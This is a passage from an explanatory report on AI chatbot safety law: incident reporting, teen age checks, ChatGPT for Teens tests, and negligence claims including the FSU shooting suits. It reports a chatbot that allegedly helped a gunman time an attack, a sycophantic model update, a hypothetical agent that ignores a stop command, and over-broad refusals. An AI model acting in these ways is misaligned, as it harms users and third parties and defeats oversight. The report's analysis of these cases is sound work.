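- **SB 53** probably doesn't apply. One person was hurt, nobody stole the weights and the model did not deceive its developer. The closest trigger is loss of control, which the law doesn't define, but a model that does what a user has tricked it into doing is more naturally a case of misuse. If the company's lawyers disagree, the report is due by December 26.
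- **The RAISE Act** is not yet in force. If the same report arrived on Friday, January 8, 2027, the answer would probably still be no. But if the company had reason to believe that the incident qualified, it would have until 7 p.m. on Monday to report it.
- **Article 73** doesn't apply, because a general chatbot is not normally a high-risk system and the injury happened outside the EU.
- **The EU code** probably doesn't require a report about an injury in California. If the man had been in Berlin, the company would have 15 days from learning of the model's role, or until December 26. For a death, the limit would be 10 days.
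- **SB 243**, California's companion chatbot law, requires annual figures on crisis referrals but no notice of an individual injury.

The 24-hour rule in SB 53 doesn't help either, even if another user is about to light a similar firework, because it covers only critical safety incidents. The company could still call emergency services, since US law lets it disclose a user's messages to prevent death or serious injury. It can also file a voluntary report through the state's portal, which is open to developers and the public, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*.

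Different facts could easily change the answer. If the chatbot had been an agent controlling a machine, and had ignored the user's command to stop and burned him, the company would find it much harder to deny that it had lost control of the model. The lead should therefore write down that night which facts the legal decision depends on, and have the lawyers review that decision again on Monday.

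## Checking users' ages and limiting what minors can do

Several of the safeguards described so far, including notices to parents and ChatGPT's stricter teen settings, do not protect a child whom the service mistakes for an adult. Treating every user as a child would deny adults features and information they are entitled to, so companies try to establish users' ages. The more reliable methods usually require more personal information.

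A 2026 survey found that 67% of 9- to 17-year-olds had used AI chatbots, according to *ChatGPT for Teens*, a product test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute. The chatbot they named most often was ChatGPT, which has a minimum age of 13.

### Five ways to establish an age

| Method | What it uses | Known error | Cost and privacy | Easy way round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared birth date | What the user types | High: in 2022 the UK regulator Ofcom found that a third of 8- to 17-year-olds with a social media profile had an adult's age on it | Almost free; reveals little | Type another year |
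| Prediction from behaviour | Account history, hours of use, topics | OpenAI has published no figures | Cheap per user once built; the company has to analyse what people do | Open a new account |
| Face estimation | A selfie or short video | Two to three years on average | A small fee; the user shows their face | Borrow an older face |
| Document check | Photo of an ID, usually with a selfie | Low if the ID is genuine and the user's own | Roughly 40 cents; reveals the user's identity | Borrow an ID |
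| Phone or app-store signal | The birth date in the phone's account | Depends on who entered the date | Almost free; can share only an age range | Use a browser or a parent's phone |

The 40-cent estimate comes from the court challenge to a Texas age-check law, in which the trial judge put the cost at $40,000 or more per 100,000 checks. Prices vary with volume and supplier, so this is only a rough guide.

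Asking for a birth date is still worthwhile because teenagers who answer honestly get the protections at once. A company can also watch for users who change their answer. Instagram's owner, Meta, estimates a user's age from their face when they try to edit their date of birth, according to the Age Check Certification Scheme's *Age Assurance Technology Trial Part D* (2025), a report on an Australian government-funded trial.

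A document check can establish a person's birth date, but it shuts out people who have no documents. According to the Australian trial, younger users, recent migrants and First Nations people are less likely to hold official ID. Documents are a poor way to separate 15-year-olds from 16-year-olds because many people of both ages have neither a driving licence nor a passport.

Apple and Google let apps request a user's age range from the account on the phone. A parent enters the child's age once, and each app receives the range but not the birth date. For a small deployer, such as a company that runs a companion app, this is probably the best value of the five methods. It fails when a child uses a tablet signed in to a parent's account.

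### How well software judges age from a face

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests facial age-estimation software on large collections of official photographs. Its basic measure is mean absolute error, the average gap in years between the estimated and true age. The best software had an error of 4.3 years in 2014, according to NIST. *Explaining facial age estimation* (Rijo, 2026) gives a more recent NIST figure of 3.08 years.

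An average error doesn't show how many minors would get through, so NIST also runs a test called Challenge 25. The name comes from shops that ask anyone who looks under 25 for ID, even though the legal limit is 18. The test's false positive rate is the share of underage people whom the software judges to be 25 or over. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that the lowest rate by May 15, 2026, was 1.7%, for software from the German company Dermalog.

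In NIST's first round in 2024, the rates ranged from 4.7% to 35.3% on good photographs from immigration offices. On pictures from border crossings, the lowest rate was 13.0%, according to Biometric Update's *Biometric age estimation graduates with high marks from NIST, ACCS*. Border officers take those pictures with a webcam, often at an angle and in poor light (NIST, 2026). A teenager's selfie in a dim bedroom probably resembles them more than an immigration photograph. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends on the use case*, adds that the ranking of the products changes with the image resolution, the threshold and the ages that matter most. A company should therefore test a product on pictures like those its users will send.

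The Australian trial tested software from 13 suppliers on more than 27,000 face images, mostly of school students. The Australian Government's *Albanese Government releases Age Assurance Technology Trial findings* calls age assurance "practical and achievable", but the detailed results show that the software did not reliably enforce an exact cut-off. With the limit set at 16, it accepted 73% of 15-year-olds, 59% of 14-year-olds and 25% of children under 13, and rejected 14% of 16-year-olds. These figures exclude two suppliers that performed consistently badly.

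The trial's solution is a buffer around the age limit. For example, a service for over-18s might accept anyone who looks 21 or older, refuse anyone who looks under 15, and ask everyone else for other evidence. The table shows the effect of different buffers if the errors followed a bell curve around the true age, with an average error of 2.3 years, roughly what the trial measured at ages 17 and 18.

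| Accept anyone who looks at least | 17½-year-olds accepted | 20½-year-olds sent for another check | 30-year-olds sent for another check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 43% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 21 | 11% | 57% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 0.5% | 94% | 4% |

If errors follow a bell curve, almost no minors pass with the limit at 25, but nearly every 20-year-old has to prove their age another way. The best rate NIST measured was 1.7%, so large overestimates are probably more common than a bell curve predicts.

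Errors also differ between groups. Hanaoka (2025), in *FATE*, reports average errors from 1.8 years for Eastern European men to 3.3 years for East African women, on good photographs of people aged 14 to 30. Errors were generally larger for women than for men. In the Australian trial, the average error was 2.55 years for people with the lightest skin and 3.01 years, or 18% more, for those with the darkest.

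This gap met the trial's standard for acceptability, a rule of thumb from US employment law, because each group's error was within 25% of the average. That test is generous, and it doesn't show whether the software tends to overestimate or underestimate a group's ages. Overestimating lets more of the group's children through, while underestimating means more of its adults have to produce ID. The trial also had too few First Nations participants to support firm conclusions about them.

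Neither set of figures covers cheating well. NIST's age test doesn't check whether a live person is in front of the camera, and Hanaoka notes that a working service usually needs that check. In July 2025, British users got past Discord's face check by showing it a character from the video game *Death Stranding*.

### Choosing between missed children and misjudged adults

A model that predicts age from behaviour also produces a score, so the company has to choose a threshold. Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 100,000 of which belong to minors, and is considering two thresholds.

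| | Catches 90% of minors, misjudges 5% of adults | Catches 97% of minors, misjudges 15% of adults |
|---|---|---|
| Minors missed | 10,000 | 3,000 |
| Adults restricted | 45,000 | 135,000 |
| Share of restricted accounts that belong to minors | 67% | 42% |

The stricter setting protects 7,000 more minors and restricts 90,000 more adults, or about 13 adults for each additional minor. That may be a good tradeoff if a restricted adult only gets milder answers and can appeal in two minutes, but it is a bad one if the adult loses the account.

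Appeals reduce the harm to adults but create other problems. At 40 cents each, checking all 135,000 adults would cost $54,000, which a service of that size can probably afford. The larger problem is that 135,000 people would have to show a company their face or ID, and those who refuse would stay restricted. Some children will also appeal, perhaps using an older brother's face. If 5% of the minors caught under the stricter setting had their restrictions lifted this way, the number left unprotected would rise from 3,000 to 7,850.

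The share of restricted accounts that belong to adults also depends on how many users are minors. On a work tool with a million accounts, 1% of them belonging to minors, the looser setting would restrict 9,000 minors and 49,500 adults, so adults would hold about 85% of the restricted accounts.

### OpenAI's age prediction

OpenAI has not published figures showing where its own model falls between these two settings. The model considers the general topics a user discusses, as well as the account signals described earlier. According to Constantin, OpenAI said in October 2026 that it had strengthened the system, which now keeps checking new signals and can move a user into the teen version later. Users can see in their settings whether the restrictions apply to them.

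An adult whom the model mistakes for a minor can appeal by submitting a selfie video or an official ID to Persona, an identity-checking company. According to TechRadar's *ChatGPT’s new age-detection feature is misfiring*, OpenAI says it never sees the image, Persona returns only a yes or no, and the data is then deleted. Complaints began during testing and continued after the global rollout in January 2026. Some came from paying subscribers, and one user threatened to cancel rather than send a selfie.

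The complaints show that the age model misjudges some adults, but not how many. Rijo points out that OpenAI has not committed to including the model's error rates in its planned Community Safety Report.

The Youth AI Safety Institute tested for the opposite error, treating minors as adults. Its staff registered several accounts as 19-year-olds and sent about 1,000 prompts over seven days while posing as young teenagers, mentioning puberty, locker combinations and middle-school homework. They also gave their age as 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but none of the accounts moved to the teen version.

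A handful of new accounts is too few to show how often the model misses minors, and a model that relies on long-term patterns may need more than a week. The tests also ended before OpenAI announced its improvements. But these accounts had almost no history, so the result is hard to reconcile with the company's policy of choosing the safer settings when it has incomplete information. A plain statement that the user is 13 is also among the easiest signals for a company to act on. It could be a joke or a line from a story, but it should at least prompt an age check.

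OpenAI could estimate its miss rate fairly easily. Many teen accounts are linked to a parent's, so the company is reasonably sure of those users' ages. It could hide the stated age from the model and count how many of these users it still identifies as minors. Teenagers who lie about their age may behave differently, so the true miss rate could be higher, but even a low estimate would be more informative than none. The company should report errors separately for users just under and just over 18, because most errors probably occur in those groups.

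### Bans and teen versions at other companies

How accurate a company's age checks need to be depends on what it does to the people it identifies as minors. Character.AI, which lets users talk to invented characters, imposed the most drastic restriction. In October 2025, after families had sued it over harm to teenagers, it announced that under-18s would lose open-ended chat by November 25. Until then, it limited their chats to two hours a day. They could still use other features, such as making stories. To enforce the ban, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside age checks.

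A ban removes the risk of a long, harmful conversation for every minor the company identifies. It also gives teenagers a strong reason to lie about their age, and those who succeed get the adult product. An adult whom the model misclassifies as a minor loses the app's main function.

Anthropic doesn't allow minors to use its Claude app. In December 2025 it described a classifier that flags users who say they are under 18, so that staff can review and close their accounts, and said it was developing another to detect subtler signs that a user is a minor. Relying mainly on what users say is sensible when flagged users can lose their accounts, because acting on vague predictions would close many adults' accounts by mistake. But a child who never mentions their age may go unnoticed.

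Google lets teenagers use its Gemini app with extra restrictions. In 2025 it began letting parents give children under 13 access through its family controls, and started estimating some US users' ages from activity such as searches and YouTube viewing. Google has far more of this data than a new chatbot company does, but relying on it means using one service's records to make decisions in another.

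In January 2026, Meta announced that it would suspend teenagers' access to its AI characters, the products most likely to encourage attachment, while it built a version with parental controls. Teenagers could still use its general assistant. xAI had done much less by then. Common Sense Media (2026) rated Grok unsafe for teenagers that month, partly because it did not adequately identify users under 18.

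### What changes in a minor's ChatGPT account

ChatGPT for Teens uses the same app as the adult version but has different settings, instructions and classifiers. It reduces exposure to graphic violence, dangerous viral challenges, depictions of self-harm, and content that promotes extreme dieting or beauty standards. It is also meant to refuse romantic, sexual and violent role play and to avoid suggesting that it has feelings. Teenagers can't switch off the content limits.

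Since the October 2026 announcement, OpenAI has been adding stricter limits on weapons information. Teen accounts will no longer get practical information about weapons or security systems, even if the question looks harmless and nothing suggests violent intent. The limits will frustrate a 17-year-old who hunts with their family or is writing a school report on locks. Adults whom the age model has mistaken for minors will have another reason to appeal.

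Parents who link their account to their teenager's can set Quiet Hours, when ChatGPT is unavailable, and Study Hours, when new chats start in a tutoring mode. They can also control memory and the use of chats for training. The teenager must agree to the link and can remove it at any time. OpenAI's terms require a parent's permission for users under 18, but the company doesn't check for it when a teenager signs up.

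### Common Sense Media's tests of ChatGPT for Teens

The Youth AI Safety Institute published its tests on October 7, 2026, and Bonifacic covered them for Engadget. Testers ran more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the teen version launched in August and half after, mostly on accounts with stated ages of 13 to 17. Psychiatrists had decided in advance that 201 of 390 mental health prompts called for a crisis resource.

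| Replies to the 201 prompts that named | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis line | 33% | 23% |
| A specific medical or mental health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis, professional or medical resource | 77% | 74% |
| A trusted adult | 87% | 94% |

The fall of about 20 replies in crisis-line referrals probably isn't due to chance, but the fall of only about six in the "any resource" row could be. The institute acknowledges that the model may have changed between the two rounds, and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so the teen settings may not have caused either fall.

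The remaining gap is a problem whatever caused it. Of the replies about suicide and self-harm, 12% offered no resource, and the share naming a crisis line fell from 88% to 77%. Nearly all replies to these prompts contained a follow-up question before the launch, often to check whether the user was safe, but only 13% did afterwards. ChatGPT also offered a crisis resource in reply to 27 of 30 questions about ADHD, none of which needed one.

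The clinicians still thought much of the advice was sound. ChatGPT refused to give a girl with an eating disorder a minimum calorie count and repeatedly told her to talk to her mother and a doctor. It also refused explicit sexual role play and generally did not provide methods of self-harm. The "unacceptable risk" rating is therefore based mainly on missed referrals and unreliable controls.

The most disputed result is that parents received no alerts when testers linked more than a dozen new teen accounts to parent accounts and discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders explicitly for between five minutes and an hour. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes OpenAI calling the findings "inaccurate" on the grounds that alerts start working only about three hours after the accounts are linked. The institute found that some of its accounts had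 been linked for longer than that and stood by its conclusion, but it didn't say how many.

The delay could explain much of the result, and the institute's theory that alerts depend on weeks of troubling history is only one possibility. But OpenAI added the three-hour requirement to its help page only after seeing the draft, so parents could not have known about it. A parent who links accounts because of an immediate worry needs to know that alerts won't work right away. Four alerts did arrive for accounts that testers had used for weeks. The two before the launch came three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure, and the two after the launch came within an hour.

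Other controls were easy to get around. A teenager could leave Study Hours by deleting "@study" from a message and bypass Quiet Hours by changing the phone's time zone. Break reminders appeared only in single chats of more than 150 messages, and none appeared in three-hour sessions split across several chats. A timer that restarts with each chat would be a poor way to meet SB 243's requirement for regular breaks. OpenAI could fix these faults without any advances in AI by enforcing the hours on its own servers and counting time across chats.

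ABC News notes that Common Sense Media receives funding from OpenAI and other companies whose products it tests. That funding would more likely make it lenient than harsh, and its published method is detailed enough for anyone, including OpenAI, to repeat the tests.

### What US law requires and what the First Amendment allows

The main federal law on children's data, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act, requires a parent's consent before a service collects personal information from a child under 13. It covers services aimed at children and companies that actually know a user is under 13. A company that runs a general chatbot may therefore take on more duties if it learns that a user is under 13.

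California's Digital Age Assurance Act, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, weakens that incentive. It requires companies that make phone and computer operating systems to ask for the user's age when someone sets up an account, and to pass an age bracket to apps that request it. Developers have to request the bracket, and the law treats those who receive it as knowing the user's age range. The law doesn't require an ID, so if someone enters a false date at setup, every app on the device will receive the wrong bracket.

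More than 20 states also require pornographic websites to check ages. In *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, decided on June 27, 2025, the Supreme Court upheld Texas's law 6–3. The law applies to commercial websites on which more than a third of the material is sexual and harmful to minors. The Court reasoned that minors have no constitutional right to such material, and that the law only incidentally burdens adults' right to it. It therefore applied intermediate scrutiny, under which a law must serve an important government interest without burdening substantially more speech than necessary.

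The *Paxton* ruling helps a state that wants age checks for sexual chatbots. It gives much weaker support for requiring them before anyone can use a general chatbot, because most of its answers, on subjects from homework to politics, are speech that minors have a right to receive. In 2011 the Court applied a stricter test and struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, and *Paxton* did not overrule that decision.

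Court rulings on broader laws have since been mixed. In August 2025 the Supreme Court let Mississippi enforce an age-check law for social media during a legal challenge, although Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the law was probably unconstitutional. In December 2025 a federal judge blocked a Texas law that would have required app stores to verify every user's age, and the state appealed. The First Amendment limits governments and leaves companies free to check ages voluntarily, so it doesn't explain a company's decision not to.

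### The UK and Australia

Since July 25, 2025, the UK's Online Safety Act has required services that allow pornography, or content encouraging suicide, self-harm or eating disorders, to use "highly effective" age assurance to keep children from seeing it. Ofcom accepts methods such as face estimation, ID checks and credit card checks, but not a birth date the user enters. Ofcom can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

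The UK's Online Safety Act fits chatbots imperfectly because Parliament wrote it mainly for search engines and services where users see one another's content. According to Ofcom, it covers chatbots that search the web, let users share what they generate, or produce pornography. A companion app that only holds private conversations could fall outside it. In February 2026 the government said it would bring all chatbots under the Act's duties on illegal content, but those duties may not cover a reply that encourages a child to diet dangerously, because such a reply may be harmful without being illegal.

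Australia has gone further on social media by requiring platforms such as Instagram and TikTok, since December 10, 2025, to take reasonable steps to stop under-16s from holding accounts. Penalties can reach A$49.5 million, and platforms can't make government ID the only way to prove age. The trial found that software accepted 73% of 15-year-olds at an exact limit of 16, so a face check without a buffer would be a weak way to comply. Meta blocked more than 750,000 accounts, according to TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards*, but that figure doesn't show how many children remained or how many older users lost their accounts.

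Separate Australian industry codes have applied to AI companion chatbots since March 9, 2026. They require services that could produce sexual conversations or content promoting self-harm to check users' ages before allowing either. These codes probably matter more to a chatbot company than the social media limit, because they apply based on what the product can generate.

### When stored identity documents leak

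Every document check creates a record that someone could steal. In October 2025 Discord disclosed that intruders had broken into a customer service supplier's systems and might have obtained ID photos from about 70,000 users. Many of those users had sent their IDs to appeal a decision about their age, so the breach heavily affected adults trying to correct a mistake.

In July 2025 the dating-safety app Tea, which checked that its users were women, exposed about 72,000 images, including some 13,000 selfies and ID photos. The company had promised in its privacy policy to delete verification selfies. Such a promise protects users only if the company also deletes the copies in backups, old databases and support tickets.

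People can't change their faces after a leak as easily as they can change a stolen password, and a driving licence shows a home address as well as a birth date. On an AI service, a leak could also connect someone's real name to an account that contains their most private conversations. Stricter age checks expose more adults to this risk. In the earlier example, the stricter setting could triple the number of adults who have to send a selfie or an ID.

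Companies can reduce the risk by trying the least revealing method first, running face estimation on the user's own phone, and keeping only the result and the date. In the Australian trial, most suppliers deleted face images after use or never sent them off the device. OpenAI's arrangement with Persona, as OpenAI describes it, follows the same principle. It may be weakest when an adult's Persona check fails and they email a passport photo to customer support. OpenAI should refuse such attachments automatically and offer another secure check.

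## Judging safeguards in a negligence case

No filter, review team or age check prevents every injury, and negligence law doesn't require one that does. An injured person who sues has to prove that the company owed them a duty to take reasonable care, that it breached this duty by doing less than a reasonable company would have done, that the breach caused the injury, and that the injury is damage the law compensates, such as physical harm or the loss of a relative.

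In the US, a judge normally decides whether a duty existed, and a jury decides whether the company breached it. The quality of the safeguards matters mainly to breach, so a company with poor safeguards can still win if it owed the injured person no duty. In *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*, Ayanian expects negligence claims over chatbots to depend largely on causation, but a case reaches that question only if it has not already failed on duty or breach.

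Courts have had little time to develop rules for AI. OPB reported that by September 2026, NPR had counted more than 30 US lawsuits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. Most concerned ChatGPT. Few of the lawsuits have produced rulings on what reasonable care requires.

### What a court can use to set the standard

The standard of care is the conduct the law expects of a reasonable company in the same circumstances. A court judges the company's conduct by what it knew, or should have known, before the injury. Several kinds of evidence can help show whether the company met the standard, but most don't settle the question alone.

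| Evidence | How a claimant might use it | How a company might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Foreseeable harm | Earlier incidents, failed tests or user reports gave warning | The warnings concerned a different danger |
| Cost of precautions | The fix was a paragraph in the system prompt | The fix would have blocked many harmless users |
| Industry practice | Competitors already had the safeguard | One cautious competitor doesn't set a legal minimum |
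| The company's own policies | Staff broke the company's rule | The rule demanded more than reasonable care |
| Published standards | The company skipped a recommended test | The standard is voluntary and general |
| Statutes | The company broke a safety law | The law was meant to prevent another kind of harm |

Internal policies are attractive evidence because a jury can easily compare a written rule with what staff did. Most US courts let jurors consider such rules but don't treat them as the legal standard. In *Wal-Mart Stores v. Wright* (2002), Indiana's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had told jurors to measure the store's care by its own manual. A company may require more of its staff than the law does, and penalizing it for this would encourage weaker rules. Because internal rules don't set the legal standard, a company also can't lower that standard by writing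 a lax rule and following it.

The best-known published standard, NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, recommends that organisations identify, measure and manage risks. A 2024 supplement on generative AI also recommends testing before release and a process for handling incidents. A company that did neither would have trouble justifying the omission. But the framework sets no maximum error rate, so a company could follow it and still release a filter that missed half of all dangerous requests.

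### The Hand formula

Judge Learned Hand put the cost of precautions into a formula in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was ashore. Hand wrote that a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution whose burden, B, is less than the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L:

B < P × L.

For a precaution that would prevent only some of the harm, P × L should be the expected harm it averts. Suppose a chatbot company could add a layer of review that would cost $4 million a year and avert one death every two years. US government agencies value a prevented death at roughly $13 million when they assess safety rules. At that value, the layer would avert $6.5 million of expected harm a year, and a company that left it out would be negligent.

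That calculation leaves out the burden on users. Suppose the layer wrongly restricts 45,000 adults, as in the earlier age-prediction example, and each would pay $60 to avoid the trouble. This adds $2.7 million, raising the burden to $6.7 million, and the company no longer has to install the layer. The modern restatement of US tort law, an influential summary by the American Law Institute, supports counting burdens on other people as well as on the defendant.

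The answer changed because of a cost that never appears in the company's accounts and nobody can measure precisely. Reasonable care would again require the layer if that cost were $55 per adult instead of $60, or if the layer prevented a few serious injuries as well as deaths. An expert witness who presents only one set of figures may therefore be hiding the assumption that decides the case.

A claimant can also argue for a cheaper precaution. Suppose the company could apply the new review only to its highest-scoring cases:

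| | Full layer | Smaller layer | Going from smaller to full |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the company | $4.0 million | $1.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Adults wrongly restricted | 45,000 | 10,000 | 35,000 |
| Total burden, at $60 per adult | $6.7 million | $2.1 million | $4.6 million |
| Deaths averted a year | 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Value of harm averted | $6.5 million | $4.55 million | $1.95 million |

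The full layer fails the test, but the smaller layer easily passes, so a company with no extra review would still be negligent. Companies should therefore compare each safeguard with the next cheaper option as well as with doing nothing. A company that rejects an expensive proposal and then does nothing more about the problem has a weak defense.

The formula leaves out how the burdens are distributed. It treats one death as equivalent to a $60 nuisance for each of about 217,000 adults, and many people would reject that exchange. It also requires the number of deaths averted, which a company can rarely know. If the full layer could avert anywhere from 0.2 to 1 death, the harm averted would be between $2.6 million and $13 million, and the formula would give no clear answer.

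Juries don't usually do this arithmetic. Judges tend to ask them what a reasonably careful person would have done, and jurors may resent a company that put a price on lives. The economist W. Kip Viscusi found in *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000) that mock jurors punished companies more for having done a cost-benefit analysis. This is perverse, because a company that never compared the options would be more likely to choose badly.

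### Why common practice does not settle the matter

A company may answer that nobody else in the industry had the safeguard either. Hand rejected that argument in *The T.J. Hooper* (1932). Two tugs had lost the coal barges they were towing in a storm off New Jersey. Neither tug had a working radio, and a radio forecast would have led their captains to take shelter. Most tug owners didn't supply radios, but Hand held the owner responsible because "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting a useful device.

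If courts always accepted common practice as a defence, an industry could protect itself by being slow to adopt safeguards. This matters in AI because a handful of companies set most of the industry's practice. Even if none of them had looked for danger across separate chats, a court could still find that they should have.

The comparison with radios is also limited because radios were cheap and already available, and they created no risk of wrongly flagging someone as planning an attack. Failing to use a new detector with a high rate of false positives is much less obviously negligent. *The T.J. Hooper* helps a claimant more when the proposed safeguard is simple, such as enforcing a teenager's Quiet Hours on the company's own servers.

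Common practice is still useful evidence. If several competitors ran a safeguard without driving away users, a company can't easily argue it was impractical. Those competitors must have been running services of similar size and purpose at the time of the injury. OpenAI's safety summaries date from May 2026, so they don't show by themselves that the industry was using such a tool in April 2025.

### When breaking or obeying a statute matters

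Breaking a safety law can prove breach without the court weighing costs. Under negligence per se, a claimant has to show that the law was meant to protect people like them from the kind of harm they suffered. In *Gorris v. Scott*, a classic English case from 1874, a shipowner broke a law requiring pens for animals on board, and a storm washed the claimant's sheep into the sea. The claim failed because the law was meant to stop disease from spreading.

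Suppose a companion app had no crisis protocol in March 2026, in violation of California's SB 243, and a user who wrote about suicide received no referral before dying. The family would have a strong argument that the violation proved breach. If the user had shot a neighbour instead, the violation would help the neighbour's case much less, because lawmakers required the protocol to address suicide and self-harm.

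States differ in how much weight they give to a violation. California presumes negligence, but the defendant can rebut this by showing that it did what a reasonable person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Florida treats some violations as proof of negligence and others only as evidence of it.

In a negligence case, violating a statute usually hurts a company more than complying with one helps it. Statutes usually set minimums, and a reasonable company may need to do more when it knows of a danger the law doesn't cover. SB 243, for example, doesn't cover safeguards that weaken in long chats. A company that published its protocol but knew the protocol failed after 200 messages could comply with the statute and still be negligent.

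A federal law could change this by overriding state rules. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order that created a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court and called for a federal law that would displace many of them but leave state child-safety laws in place. An executive order can't repeal a state statute or abolish a negligence claim, and no federal statute appears to have displaced the state chatbot laws by early December 2026. A federal law that displaced them might still leave ordinary negligence claims in place, depending on its wording.

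### The duty to protect people a user might hurt

People generally have a legal duty to avoid creating unreasonable risks to others. The law is much more reluctant to require someone to prevent a crime that another person chooses to commit. For example, a passer-by who overhears a threat in a café normally has no legal duty to call the police.

The main exception comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. A student told a university psychologist that he intended to kill an easily identifiable young woman. The psychologist told the campus police, who briefly detained the student, but nobody warned the woman or her family, and he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who knows, or by professional standards should know, that a patient poses a serious danger must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim.

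The *Tarasoff* court based the duty on the special relationship between therapist and patient. In 1980 it declined to extend the duty to a threat against an unnamed child in a neighbourhood, partly because officials could not usefully warn every parent. Courts elsewhere have resisted *Tarasoff*, including a Florida appeals court in 1991.

A chatbot company resembles a therapist in some ways. Users confide in the chatbot, and the company can read what they wrote and end the relationship by closing the account. But the company has not examined the user and may not know their name, and most of its users want help with ordinary tasks. If courts imposed a therapist's duty on it, they would also have to decide whether a threat in a short story required a warning. The dissenters in *Tarasoff* feared that patients would stop confiding in therapists, and chatbot users could respond the same way.

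A claimant can avoid some of these difficulties by arguing that the chatbot itself increased the danger. Florida's Supreme Court held in *McCain v. Florida Power Corporation* (1992) that a defendant whose conduct creates a foreseeable zone of risk owes a duty to the people within it. Under that approach, a court asks what ChatGPT contributed to an attack, and the claimant doesn't have to show that the user was like a patient.

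A company that voluntarily undertakes a service that protects others may also have a duty to perform it carefully. The claimant usually has to show that careless performance increased the risk, that someone relied on the service, or that the company had taken over another party's duty. In *Clay Electric Cooperative v. Johnson* (2003), a truck had hit and killed a boy walking beneath a broken street light, and Florida's Supreme Court allowed a claim against the company that had agreed to maintain the lights.

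### The Florida State University suits

On April 17, 2025, a gunman killed two people and injured others at Florida State University (FSU). Several victims and relatives have since sued OpenAI. One victim's widow sued in May 2026 (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*), and a survivor sued in August (Sutton, 2026, *FSU shooting survivor sues OpenAI, claims ChatGPT helped plan fatal campus attack*).

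Elizabeth Mall's *Complaint and Demand for Jury Trial* (2026) is one of the fullest statements of the case against OpenAI. Mall, who was wounded in the attack, alleges that the accused student, Phoenix Ikner, told ChatGPT about his loneliness, bullying and depression. She says he also discussed earlier school shootings, uploaded photographs of guns, and asked how much media attention a shooting at FSU would receive. When he asked what time the student union was busiest, ChatGPT allegedly gave a two-hour period around lunch. The attack began within that period. Mall says that ChatGPT gave him a suicide hotline only twice, although he asked about suicide many times.

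Mall brings four negligence claims, along with product liability claims and one for aiding the attack. The negligence claims allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT carelessly, failed to warn of its risks, let a dangerous person keep using it, and carried out its own safety work badly.

OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the FSU shooting before either side presents evidence. According to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*, it argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the shooting. At this stage, the judge must assume the claimant's alleged facts are true and decide whether they would amount to a legal claim. Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit* covers the widow's reply to OpenAI's free speech defence.

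OpenAI's argument about knowledge is strongest against the claim that it should have called the police. Mall doesn't allege that any employee read Ikner's chats before the attack. She says OpenAI had "actual knowledge" through the content of the logs, but by that standard OpenAI would know the contents of hundreds of millions of people's conversations.

The same problem affects the claim that OpenAI let a dangerous person keep using ChatGPT. Florida's Supreme Court held in *Kitchen v. K-Mart* (1997) that a shop that sold a gun to a visibly drunk customer could be liable to the person he shot. But the clerk in that case could see the customer. To use the comparison, Mall needs to persuade the court that OpenAI should have had a similar way to observe its users.

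The argument is weaker against her claim about design. ChatGPT's answers came from OpenAI's own product, and the company could foresee that some users would ask for help with violence. In May 2025, a Florida federal judge accepted similar reasoning in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and allowed negligence claims over the death of a 14-year-old Character.AI user to proceed. She found that the boy's mother had adequately alleged that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk of harm. That ruling doesn't bind the judge in the FSU cases, and it involved harm to the user himself. The parties later agreed to settle.

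If Mall establishes a duty, she will still have to identify what a reasonable company would have done differently. She lists 16 safeguards that she says were available, from "prompt shields" to independent audits. Some would probably have made little difference. Prompt shields, for example, mainly catch attempts to manipulate a model, and Ikner apparently did not need to manipulate ChatGPT.

Her best candidate is a system that combines warning signs across conversations. No single question would have justified a call to the police, but questions about guns, suicide, earlier massacres and the busiest hour at a particular building are different kinds of evidence. Mall also points out that ChatGPT already had a memory feature, on by default, that used earlier chats to personalise later ones. She can argue that if OpenAI could carry a user's preferences from one chat to another, it could also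 have carried a warning.

The cost of such a system depends on how many innocent users would match the same pattern. If 2,000 accounts matched each month and each took 15 minutes to review, the work would take 500 hours a month, or about four reviewers at a total of $400,000 a year. At $13 million per death, the review would be worthwhile if it prevented one death every 32 years. If 2 million accounts matched, the same review would need nearly 4,000 people and cost about $385 million a year, so it would have to prevent about 30 deaths annually. A jury would learn more from evidence of how many accounts matched in early 2025 than from another selection of Ikner's messages.

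Some of Mall's other evidence concerns events after the shooting. She cites the overly flattering GPT-4o update, but its release began a week after the shooting, so Ikner can't have been using that version. OpenAI's lack of a launch test for sycophancy is still relevant, but it doesn't show that the earlier model flattered him dangerously. Mall also describes a summer 2025 meeting about violent users, although she acknowledges that it took place after her injury.

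### The Tumbler Ridge suits

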